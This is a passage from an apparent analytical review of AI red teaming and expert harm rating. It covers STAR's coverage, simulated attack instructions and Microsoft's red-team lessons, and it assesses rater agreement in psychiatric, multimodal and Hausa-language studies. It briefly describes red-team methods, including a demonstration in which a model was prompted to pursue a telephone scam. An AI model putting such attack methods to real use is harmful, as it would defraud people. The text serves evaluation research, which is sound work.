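When the two ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person arbitrated. They read the dialogue and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings. Most arbitrators weighed both arguments rather than simply taking a side. Their reasoning also showed where the rules were ambiguous, for instance over whether a story that contains a stereotype promotes it, or whether a disclaimer excuses what follows.

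This procedure misses some important disagreements. If one annotator chose "probably broken" and the other "probably not broken", they disagreed about whether there was a violation, but no arbitrator saw the case because their ratings were only one step apart. The evidence for arbitration is also qualitative. Weidinger and colleagues give examples of thoughtful reasoning, but they do not report a test of whether arbitration produces better labels than a third independent vote would.

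Overall, the annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the scale to broken or not broken. STAR standardised the search and the questions, but people still made the final judgement from their impressions rather than by a rule of the kind Meehl had in mind, and disagreement among experts remained a problem.

### What STAR found about coverage

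Weidinger and colleagues compared the STAR dialogues with three other collections to see whether the instructions had directed people to the planned areas. The first came from the 2022 Anthropic exercise, in which Anthropic told people little more than to make the AI behave badly. The second came from a public contest at DEF CON in 2023, and the third consisted of real conversations that users had flagged for undesirable model behavior.

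The researchers took samples of similar size from each collection. A language model converted each dialogue into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an algorithm called UMAP reduced each list to two coordinates, so that similar dialogues lay close together on a map. The researchers then grouped the dialogues into 20 clusters and labelled each cluster by hand. The table shows seven of the clusters, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

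| Topic cluster | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON, 2023 | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | 12% | under 1% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
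| Image analysis and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

The STAR dialogues cluster in the areas testers were told to target, which is good evidence that planners can direct a large group of testers. Weidinger and colleagues also argue that the earlier exercises clustered despite their more open instructions, in areas that their organisers had not named as main targets. They conclude that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than structured ones.

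The counts support the weaker conclusion that structure gives control over where people look, but they don't show that it makes people look more widely. The three largest clusters hold 56% of the STAR dialogues, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. By this rough measure STAR was the most concentrated of the three exercises, as one might expect given that its plan singled out hate speech and stereotypes.

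It also cannot show which method finds more harm. The exercises used different models, testers and aims, so any of these might explain a difference in topics. The clusters record what the conversations were about, not how badly the model behaved, and the style of a model's replies can affect where a dialogue falls on the map. To isolate the effect of structure, researchers would have to assign testers at random to open or structured instructions and have everyone attack the same model for the same length of time.

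All three exercises rarely covered some of the topics that real users flagged most often. Advice, recommendations, images and software made up over 40% of flagged conversations, but only about 1% of the dialogues in each exercise. Some of those flags were probably for poor answers rather than dangerous ones, and STAR did not let testers upload files. Still, the gap was as wide for the planned exercise as for the others.

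### Members of the targeted group as raters

Weidinger and colleagues treat lived experience as a form of expertise because they think members of a group know the insults and stereotypes used against it. To test this, they had people outside the targeted group judge some dialogues. Group members found a rule broken in 45% of dialogues. The figure for outsiders is 30% in the paper's text, 39% in its results table and 38% in an appendix. The smaller difference, six or seven percentage points, is safer to use.

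Nearly all of it came from hate speech, where group members found violations in 50% of dialogues and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. (The table still has an oddity. The outsiders' combined rate of 39% is lower than their rate for either rule, which should not happen if all three figures cover the same dialogues.)

A higher rate of flagging doesn't establish better recognition. Group members may have caught violations that outsiders missed, or they may have had a lower threshold for flagging, and without an independent standard nobody can calculate d′ for either group. The written explanations suggest that the two groups also responded to different cues. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to object when the user said something offensive and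 the model failed to challenge it, and more likely to accept a dialogue because the model had refused or added a disclaimer.

Testers who targeted their own group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of dialogues, which was not significantly different from the 29% for other testers. In this study, personal experience affected how people judged outputs but had no clear effect on whether they could get the model to break the rule.

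The plan's clearest benefit was revealing a pattern that no single dialogue could show and that free exploration would probably have missed. The instructions assigned target groups at random, including combinations of race and gender, so the researchers could test whether these combinations had effects beyond those of race and gender separately. They did, for both hate speech (p = 0.004) and stereotypes (p = 0.016). The researchers found no significant difference between races or between genders taken separately, but the model was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped content about some groups of non-White women. The analysis of which groups were affected was exploratory, so it needs to be repeated on other models.

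### Finding only what the plan names

The main objection to structured red teaming is that testers who follow a plan find only the harms listed in it. STAR found a great deal about race and gender because its instructions directed testers to those topics. If nobody thought to include a harm, testers won't try to elicit it, and the formula above gives a zero chance of finding it, however large the programme.

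Red-teaming plans can become narrow in practice. *Organization Matters*, an interview study of 17 practitioners in China, describes a team at a large social media company that tested a system for writing comments under users' posts. Each of the team's four members had a list of keywords to monitor, and they discussed only those keywords when they met. Interviewees generally made little use of research on real users. An outside tester said that a client's managers became angry and ordered his team to stop its attacks, which suggests that the people who control a plan may prefer it to find less. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues similarly conclude that the makers of red-teaming datasets tended to overlook the context of a conversation and the particular user.

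The most detailed evidence on instructions comes from simulations in the 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues. They suspected that instructions create a framing effect, in which the way a task is presented changes how others respond. To test this, they had a language model rewrite instructions from five real exercises with human testers. The rewrites covered three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy), each at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named the whole category, the next named loss of life, and the narrowest also included a request for steps to make ricin, a poison.

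This gave 45 sets of instructions. The same attacking model used each set to write 100 attacks and refined them against five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 10 and counted 6 or more as a success.

Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broadest instructions, 16.1% with the intermediate ones and 17.3% with the narrowest. Success fell steadily as the instructions became more detailed for physical harm, from 14.6% to 12.5%, and for harm to autonomy, from 19.2% to 15.3%. For psychological harm, attacks with the narrowest instructions succeeded most often, at 22.7%. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when they defined the harm (15.1% against 18.7%).

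In Feffer and colleagues' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm named multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The choice of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. They conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", and that a test cannot certify the absence of harms that its instructions never mentioned.

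That conclusion is logically sound, but the simulations support only part of it. No human testers took part. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so the results may not apply to people, who can ask what an instruction means or ignore it. The simulations also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they uncovered, so they did not directly test whether narrow instructions make testers miss unexpected failures.

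The figures on detail also need care, because a lower success rate doesn't mean that the narrow test was worse. Models have strong safeguards against requests about ricin, and one set of working instructions for making it is far more serious than a mild success under "physical harm". The results for examples and definitions are weaker still, because these varied only between the five original exercises, and some other difference between the exercises might explain the gap. However, Feffer and colleagues reproduced the main findings with a more advanced commercial model, both as attacker and as target.

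Supporters of planning can accept most of this, since open-ended instructions also shape what testers look for. Testers told only to make a model misbehave will rely on their own idea of misbehaviour, which nobody has written down. With a plan, outsiders can at least read the instructions and ask what is missing. This is why Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish the instructions alongside the results, or to describe their main features if the exact wording would help attackers.

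### Revising the plan

Planners can also change a plan when they learn something new. Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, gives the fullest account of how this happens. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They argue that benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm" and so are of little use when a model gains an ability that nobody has tested before. In those cases the red team explores first, then helps to define the new category of harm and builds tests for it.

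For example, as language models became more persuasive, the team asked how a criminal might use one. They got a model to accept the aim of scamming someone with a prompt, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to software that turned its text into speech and the victim's speech into text. This produced a working demonstration of an automated telephone scam. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible harm and working backwards to the attack, because this is more likely to produce findings that matter outside the laboratory.

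Their work on users in distress moved closer to a fixed plan. Team members played people who had lost a relative, wanted mental health advice or talked of harming themselves. They then began to write guidelines with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine, in effect turning expert judgement into a rubric for later testers. The guidelines describe the scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harms by severity.

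Planning becomes useful again once a category of harm is known. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team wrote prompts that mentioned a secretary and a boss without specifying their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Fifty images give a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, so the test could reveal a strong bias but not a slight one. The team also wrote PyRIT, software that automates attacks and helps estimate how often a failure occurs. Testers and developers put Microsoft's Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair. Repeating the same tests in each round is valuable because a repair may introduce new problems.

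This is a good answer to the charge that plans are rigid, but it explains less fully who notices a new kind of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on people for that. They write that testers should ask themselves "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?", and that only specialists can accurately assess answers in fields such as medicine and chemical weapons. So part of Microsoft's case for adaptable testing depends on the expert judgement that structured red teaming is supposed to discipline. The team that did the work also wrote the account, which doesn't report how many new categories the team found, how many it missed or how long it took to add one to the tests.

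Timing also limits revision. In many of the organisations that *Organization Matters* describes, red teaming took place after developers had built the product and shortly before its release, when there was little opportunity to act on a surprise. User complaints are another source of new categories. Comparing STAR's topics with the conversations users had flagged would show that the next plan should include more requests for advice and more work with software. But complaints arrive only after people have met the problem, and cover only harms that users recognise and choose to report.

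## The conditional view of expert intuition

Microsoft advises testers to ask whether an output makes them uncomfortable. This works only if their discomfort usually indicates harm. Under the conditional view, that depends on whether the work has stable patterns and whether the testers have learned them from quick feedback.

The best-known version came from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had expected to disagree. Kahneman belonged to the "heuristics and biases" tradition, whose members, like Meehl, look for flaws in expert judgement. Klein, who developed the recognition-primed decision model, belonged to "naturalistic decision making", whose members study skilled people at work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reported that after several years of discussion they agreed on most matters of substance. Their sharpest remaining differences were emotional,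 as Kahneman still enjoyed seeing overconfident experts proved wrong and Klein enjoyed hearing about formal procedures that failed.

### Regular cues and quick feedback

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition, as Klein did in his earlier model. For intuition to be reliable, the situation must contain valid cues, which are features that have a stable relationship to what is actually happening or what will happen next. The expert must also have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

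One study they cite looked at nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't explain how. Interviewers took them through particular cases and found a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Share traders, by contrast, have no valid cues to learn, however long they work. If public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. Valid cues don't have to give certainty. Good poker players still lose hands, but their skill improves their chances.

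Confidence is a poor guide because it depends largely on whether the evidence fits together, not on how good the evidence is. Kahneman learned this in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. A rater could likewise feel sure that an answer is dangerous because it is long, technical and set out in numbered steps. These features fit together, but they often occur together and are weak evidence of whether the instructions would work.

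Good feedback can make people's confidence match their accuracy. Larrick and Feiler (2015) report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that when weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, whereas people in many other studies who felt 90% sure were right about 70% of the time. Knowing whether a particular person's confidence matches their accuracy requires a record of their past judgements.

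### Skill in some parts of a job

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, offered an explanation for why researchers had reached such different conclusions about experts. Those who found flawed judgement had mostly studied people who assess human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Those who found impressive skill had mostly studied static subjects such as physics. He identified features of the work itself that favour good performance:

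| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| the material stays the same | the material changes |
| decisions concern things | decisions concern behaviour |
| experts agree about the material | experts disagree about it |
| problems are fairly predictable | problems are less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| tasks repeat | each task is unique |
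| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem breaks down into parts | the problem does not break down |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Rating AI outputs has features from both columns. A saved reply doesn't change while the rater reads it, and the work is repetitive. But the rater often has to predict how a person will behave after reading the reply, usually without learning what happened. Some entries may be results of expertise as much as causes of it, since experts who understand their subject will tend to develop decision aids and agree more with each other.

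Shanteau found real skill in some professionals, including livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance in others, including psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. He found both among nurses, physicians and auditors. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning skill in some tasks of a profession but not others, and believe it is the rule. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

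Fractionated expertise encourages overconfidence, because success in one task can make a professional feel competent in another. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) suggests that experts outside their field still get a strong, quick impression, which makes checking seem unnecessary, whereas a novice's weaker impression prompts more careful thought. Klein, however, found that engineers and weather forecasters typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer directly from their mistakes.

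### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth studied how people can learn the wrong lesson from experience. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York doctor famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. The doctor felt each patient's tongue and predicted the disease, and he was invariably right because his hands were spreading it. Hogarth called a learning environment "wicked" if feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and "kind" if it is accurate and plentiful.

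Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the distinction more precise by comparing the setting in which people learn with the one in which they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically, in which case more experience may not help. For instance, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have performed.

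Raters face the same problem if auditors check only the outputs that raters flag, because the raters then learn about their false alarms but never about the harmful outputs they passed. Checking a random sample of passed outputs may reveal few of these misses. Take again the rater who flags 80% of harmful outputs and 20% of harmless ones, and suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. The rater passes 7,940 outputs, of which only 20 are harmful. An auditor who rechecks a random 200 of the passed outputs will find, on average, 0.5 harmful ones.

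An employer can reduce wickedness, because it often comes from how people learn rather than from the subject itself. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* makes this point with Hogarth's example of emergency doctors. Diseases have valid signs, but patients move to another ward or go home before the doctors see how treatment turned out. A hospital could send the outcomes back to them. Larrick and Feiler add that people can learn from cases others have collected, as medical students do, and practise rare events in simulators, as pilots do. None of these remedies helps if the cues have no stable meaning.

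### Four rating tasks

None of these psychologists tested their ideas on people who rate AI outputs. The comparison below is analysis, and its last column contains predictions, not findings.

| Task | Cues | Feedback | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent policy violation, with audited decisions | Recurring words, targets and requests | An auditor's ruling, soon afterwards | Fast and accurate judgements of whether an output breaks the policy |
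| Reply to a suicidal user | Clear for gross errors, weak for the effect on the user | None on what happened to the user | Good detection of gross errors, overconfidence about the rest |
| Technical answer that might help build a weapon | Strong for whether the steps work, weak for whether they would help an attacker | Laboratory experience of the science, none of misuse | Good checks of the science, less reliable estimates of danger |
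| Change in a model's manner after an update | Tone, length and phrasing across many replies | Quick if raters can compare versions, none on long-term effects | Good detection of the change, poor judgement of its importance |

The audited task comes closest to the conditions in which intuition develops well. But raters learn from the auditor's rulings what breaks the policy, not what injures people, so they can become excellent at enforcing a bad policy. If auditors see the rater's decision first and tend to defer to it, the rater, like the typhoid doctor, will produce the evidence that confirms their own judgement.

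Experienced raters might also do this task better without a checklist. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Reading a list of the features in the picture beforehand made trainees more accurate, but it made family doctors and dermatologists less accurate. Raters may differ in the same way, in which case a rubric would help newcomers most.

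When a user is suicidal, a rater can easily see that a reply describes a lethal method or urges the person to act. It is much harder to know whether a warm but vague reply will comfort the person or leave them feeling dismissed. Finding out what the user did next would give only limited feedback, because it might have had other causes. A clinician's experience comes mainly from patients who returned for treatment. Kahneman and Klein list suicide attempts among the outcomes that formulas predicted much better than clinicians did in the review by Grove and colleagues. Rating a reply differs from predicting an attempt, but judging the reply's effect involves some of the same uncertainty. If the conditional view is right, years of rating such replies will increase confidence more than accuracy, and psychiatrists may disagree about the less obvious cases.

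The weapons task is a clear case of fractionated expertise. A chemist who has run similar reactions has had years of quick, unambiguous feedback on whether a procedure works. But whether an answer would help an attacker also depends on the attacker's skill and materials and on what they could have found elsewhere, which the chemist has had no practice in judging. Kahneman and Klein describe how people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. When asked to guess the final grades of a student who could read fluently at four, most people choose grades as impressive as her early reading. In the same way, the chemist may judge whether the answer is correct instead of whether it is dangerous.

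Expertise can even make it harder to judge whether a beginner could follow a set of weapons instructions. Larrick and Feiler explain that skilled people stop noticing the steps they perform automatically and lose touch with how a novice sees the task. Asking a chemist may therefore give a test programme a worse answer than watching beginners attempt a harmless procedure of similar difficulty.

Some evidence about the change in a model's manner comes from a related task. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked nine people to decide whether each of 60 articles came from a human or an AI model. The five who often used chatbots for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged 4% of the human ones (d′ of roughly 3.2). The other four identified 56.7% and wrongly flagged 51.7% (d′ of about 0.1). Yet the two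 groups reported similar confidence, 4.39 and 4.03 out of 5, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak impressions make novices cautious.

The researchers gave no training or feedback, but regular users may have learned from chatbots in much the same way as they would from correction. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows that a chatbot wrote it, so regular users see many correctly labelled examples. The result therefore may not conflict with the feedback condition.

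The skill mostly carried over to a new model. When Russell and colleagues tested the five regular users on o1-Pro, which OpenAI had just released, four still identified at least 90% of its articles. The fifth fell to 16.7% after relying too much on signs of informality. The group's average confidence dropped only to 4.21, and a majority vote still identified 96.7% of the articles. The experiment was small and tested whether people could recognise AI writing, not whether they could recognise harm. It supports the prediction that raters can learn to notice a model's manner, but it doesn't show that they can tell which changes matter.

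### Checking the conditions in advance

The conditional view is useful for planning only if an organisation can check its conditions before relying on the experts. Feedback is the easier condition to check. Hogarth's questions, which Commoncog reproduces, cover how often someone has made this kind of judgement, whether they know their track record, how clear and prompt the feedback was, whether anything biased it, and how much luck was involved. A manager could answer most of these for a team of raters in an afternoon.

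The validity of cues is harder to establish. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge this, citing Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts. The outcome was not obvious when he began, but fifteen years later it was clear that experts made no better long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the events were unpredictable. That is plausible, but the reasoning can easily become circular. If we judge whether cues were valid by whether the experts succeeded, no result could count against the view.

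People can also apply the same conditions and reach opposite verdicts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) cite Kahneman and Klein and say that important tasks in intelligence analysis and the evaluation of sensitive content arguably meet the conditions. Shanteau put intelligence analysts among the poor performers. Both could be right about different tasks, since an analyst might identify a vehicle in a photograph well and predict a government's intentions badly. If so, "intelligence analysis" is too broad a category to assess. Goldfarb and colleagues work at or with Forum AI, which builds evaluations from expert judgement, so they have an interest in the answer. Their experts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 when judging the neutrality of AI news answers by written standards, but alpha measures agreement between raters and does not show that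 their judgements were correct.

The best check is still to test raters on cases with known answers. This can be done for audited policy violations and for the scientific part of a weapons answer. But nobody has the answers for how a reply affects a suicidal user, so nobody can confirm that the cues are valid either. Missing feedback is therefore a good reason to doubt a quick judgement, but a job that seems to meet both conditions still needs a test.

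### Unfamiliar harm and a sense of what is normal

An unfamiliar harm seems to fail the conditions by definition. A rater whose training never described it has had no practice in recognising it and no feedback on attempts to do so. In Hogarth and colleagues' terms, the situation where the rater must judge contains something that the learning setting left out. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its structural supports. Other fires had given them no opportunity to learn how such a building would behave.

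But a rater who knows ordinary outputs well may still notice a strange one, as supporters of trained raters argue. Kahneman and Klein consider recognising an anomalous situation a mark of real expertise, and describe doctors who realise that a patient fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. They explain that they distrust confidence because it involves trying to judge the source of a thought, which people do badly, while noticing an anomaly involves comparing the case with patterns in the outside world.

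The definition therefore rules out a trained intuition that the output is harmful, but not a trained intuition that it is unusual, which is useful but much weaker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 10,000 outputs are harmful in an unfamiliar way, and that 10 of those look odd, as do 190 harmless outputs. A rater who flags every odd output will flag 200, of which 10 are harmful. This narrows the search a great deal, since 5% of the flagged outputs are harmful, compared with 0.2% of all outputs. But 95% of the flags are false alarms, and the rater misses the 10 harmful outputs that look ordinary.

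After a major update, many harmless outputs may look strange until raters have read enough of them, so raters' sense that something is wrong will be least informative when a new model is most likely to have new faults. Hogarth and colleagues note that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn how it changes, as they learn the seasons. Successive versions of a model may have too little in common for raters to learn how they change.

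Unfamiliar harms are a problem for fixed rules too. Kahneman and Klein say that building a reliable formula requires a suitable list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. None of these requirements is met at first for an unfamiliar harm. A quick sense that something is odd can then only start an investigation, in which people slowly work out what the output could do and to whom.

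## Do expert ratings measure harm?

Much of the argument about trained raters rests on the assumption that their ratings measure harm. If they do, experts should give the same output similar scores, rewording an output without changing its meaning should not change its scores, and outputs with worse scores should do more damage when people act on them. Researchers have often tested agreement between experts and occasionally tested the effect of wording, but they have hardly tested the link to real damage, which matters most.

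### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The most detailed study of agreement between experts comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), most of them at Stanford University, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages.

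Each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. One was how severe the harm would be if the user followed the reply, and another was how likely the user was to act on any harmful content. The other six concerned the quality of the reply. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. They did not know which model had written each reply.

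The psychiatrists agreed poorly on every factor. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 is poor under the guideline that Jafari and colleagues follow. The last three columns of the table give each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC, single rater | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
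| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC for severity of harm only to 0.41. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an ICC of 0.75 would require averaging 14 psychiatrists' scores for severity of harm and 32 for boundaries.

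Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the American diagnostic manual, in which agreement between clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. They also cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Psychiatrists probably don't agree better when they rate a few paragraphs written to someone they have never met.

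Interviews after the rating suggested that the three psychiatrists had different ideas of what a good reply should do. Psychiatrist A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it could not. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and failed replies that were safe but cold. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually cannot know. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from coherent clinical outlooks rather than careless rating, and that more training would not remove it.

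### How far to trust these figures

The study had only three raters, one for each clinical outlook, so it cannot separate the effect of an outlook from a rater's personal habits. Each psychiatrist rated every reply only once, so the study also cannot show whether they would have given the same scores a month later. The interviews are weaker evidence than they seem, because people can usually produce a coherent reason for a rating after they have given it.

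The replies were also mostly harmless. The researchers did not attack the models, so the psychiatrists had few dangerous replies to recognise. Psychiatrist C's average of 4.78 for likelihood of harm means that C gave at least 78% of the replies the top score. When replies differ little, the ICC is lower, because real differences between them make up a smaller share of the variation in scores. For example, if differences between raters and random error together contribute a variance of 0.5, and the replies differ a lot, with a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. If the replies' variance is only 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 0.17, even though the raters are just as careful.

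Bunching cannot explain all of the low agreement, though. Average scores for active listening were between 3.5 and 4, leaving room for higher and lower ratings, but the ICC was still below 0.3.

A more awkward problem is that the paper describes the harm scales in two opposite ways. In the appendix's rubric, a severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm. But when Jafari and colleagues interpret C's scores, they write that higher numbers mean more harm. They conclude that, of the three raters, C found the replies the most dangerous and the least helpful, and they treat this as a sign of a unified outlook. If C followed the rubric, C found the replies safer than the other two raters did, while thinking them poor in other ways.

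The rubric probably gives the correct direction for the severity scale. The psychiatrists had its wording on screen as they rated, and all three gave average severity scores of about 4 or more. If the scale ran the other way, those scores would mean that they judged a typical reply from a commercial chatbot to be close to lethal. Reversing the scale does not change how well raters agree, so the ICCs are unaffected, but the account of C's outlook needs revising.

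The psychiatrists' ratings of severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914. Jafari and colleagues infer that the psychiatrists formed one overall impression of risk rather than judging the two separately. A single impression would fit the recognition model, but the rubric explains at least part of the correlation. A harmless reply should score 5 on both scales, and a harmful one should lose points on both. In a set of mostly harmless replies, the two scores would correlate even if the psychiatrists considered them separately.

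The dispute over boundaries also seems to come partly from a fault in the rubric. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, and explained in the interview that a reply deserved a high score only if it explicitly said it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Under the rubric, a reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care. A reply that recommends care but has no disclaimer fits neither description, so A and C may each have applied half of the rule.

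The psychiatrists would probably have agreed much more if they had answered separate questions. Anyone can check whether a reply says that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether a chatbot must always include a disclaimer, but their ratings would no longer have mixed that difference in values with the facts.

Two other figures on boundaries are less striking than they appear. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A rated 4, but C also gave a 2 to 92% of all replies. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues describe as systematic disagreement worse than chance. However, alpha falls below zero whenever raters keep to different parts of the scale. If one rater always gave 4 and another always gave 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater was reacting to the replies.

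According to the abstract, replies about suicide and self-harm produced more disagreement than any other category, but the paper's own breakdown puts replies that might reinforce hallucinations slightly higher. The paper measures disagreement by how far the three scores lay from their average. This was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. It would be 0.44 if two raters agreed and the third was one point away. The differences are small, but serious cases seem harder to agree on. Seven of the ten replies that most divided the psychiatrists concerned suicide or self-harm, although such replies made up only a fifth of the set.

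### Agreement in other studies

Raters agree much more on some other material. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 red teamers wrote 726 prompts asking for help with crimes, disinformation or unethical acts, half of them text only and half text with an image. Four models answered the prompts, and 17 trained annotators rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, with about 16 ratings per answer. Agreement (alpha) was 0.80 overall, and ranged from 0.53 on Claude Sonnet 3.5's answers to 0.82 on GPT-4o's.

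This does not show that the annotators were better raters than the psychiatrists. A model often either refuses a request for help with a crime or complies with it, so people can easily tell the answers apart. Agreement was lowest for Claude Sonnet 3.5, the safest of the four models, whose answers nearly all received the same score.

A follow-up study shows how much the choice of statistic affects measured agreement. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same prompts to four newer models and had 12 annotators rate the answers. Across all eight models, alpha ranged from 0.28 to 0.94, while AC2 ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 on the same ratings. AC2 estimates chance agreement differently and falls much less when most outputs get the same score.

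| Model | Rated "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The annotators gave GPT-5's answers identical scores more often than Pixtral's, yet alpha is far lower for GPT-5. GPT-5's high AC2 means that annotators seldom gave one of its answers very different scores. The low alpha means that they agreed little on which of its answers were worse than the rest. A developer searching a mostly safe model for a few harmful outputs needs annotators to agree on which answers are worse, so a high AC2 should not be very reassuring.

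(The two papers also give different alphas for what appear to be the same ratings: 0.53 and 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and 0.82 and 0.94 for GPT-4o. The researchers may have treated refusals differently, since the value for Pixtral 12B, which rarely refused, hardly changed.)

Low agreement can also come from an ambiguous question. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in English and in Hausa, a language spoken across northern Nigeria. Two fluent Hausa speakers rated the 128 answers without seeing each other's scores. They agreed well on whether an answer was clinically correct (kappa 0.70) but poorly on whether it was harmful (kappa 0.22).

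The raters agreed on harm for 82.8% of the answers. Kappa was low partly because they called most answers harmless, which made chance agreement about 78%. But when Gabriel and colleagues read the 22 answers on which the raters differed, they found that in nearly all of them a model had responded to an emergency in broken or evasive Hausa, which the first rater called harmful and the second did not. The first rater considered the consequences, reasoning that a person who needs urgent advice and gets nonsense comes to harm, while the second looked for harmful content. The rubric did not specify which definition of harm to use.

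The correctness scale was much clearer, because Gabriel and colleagues had based it on Nigeria's national treatment guidelines and listed statements that no answer should contain. The same two people, reading the same answers, therefore agreed well or badly depending on which scale they were using.

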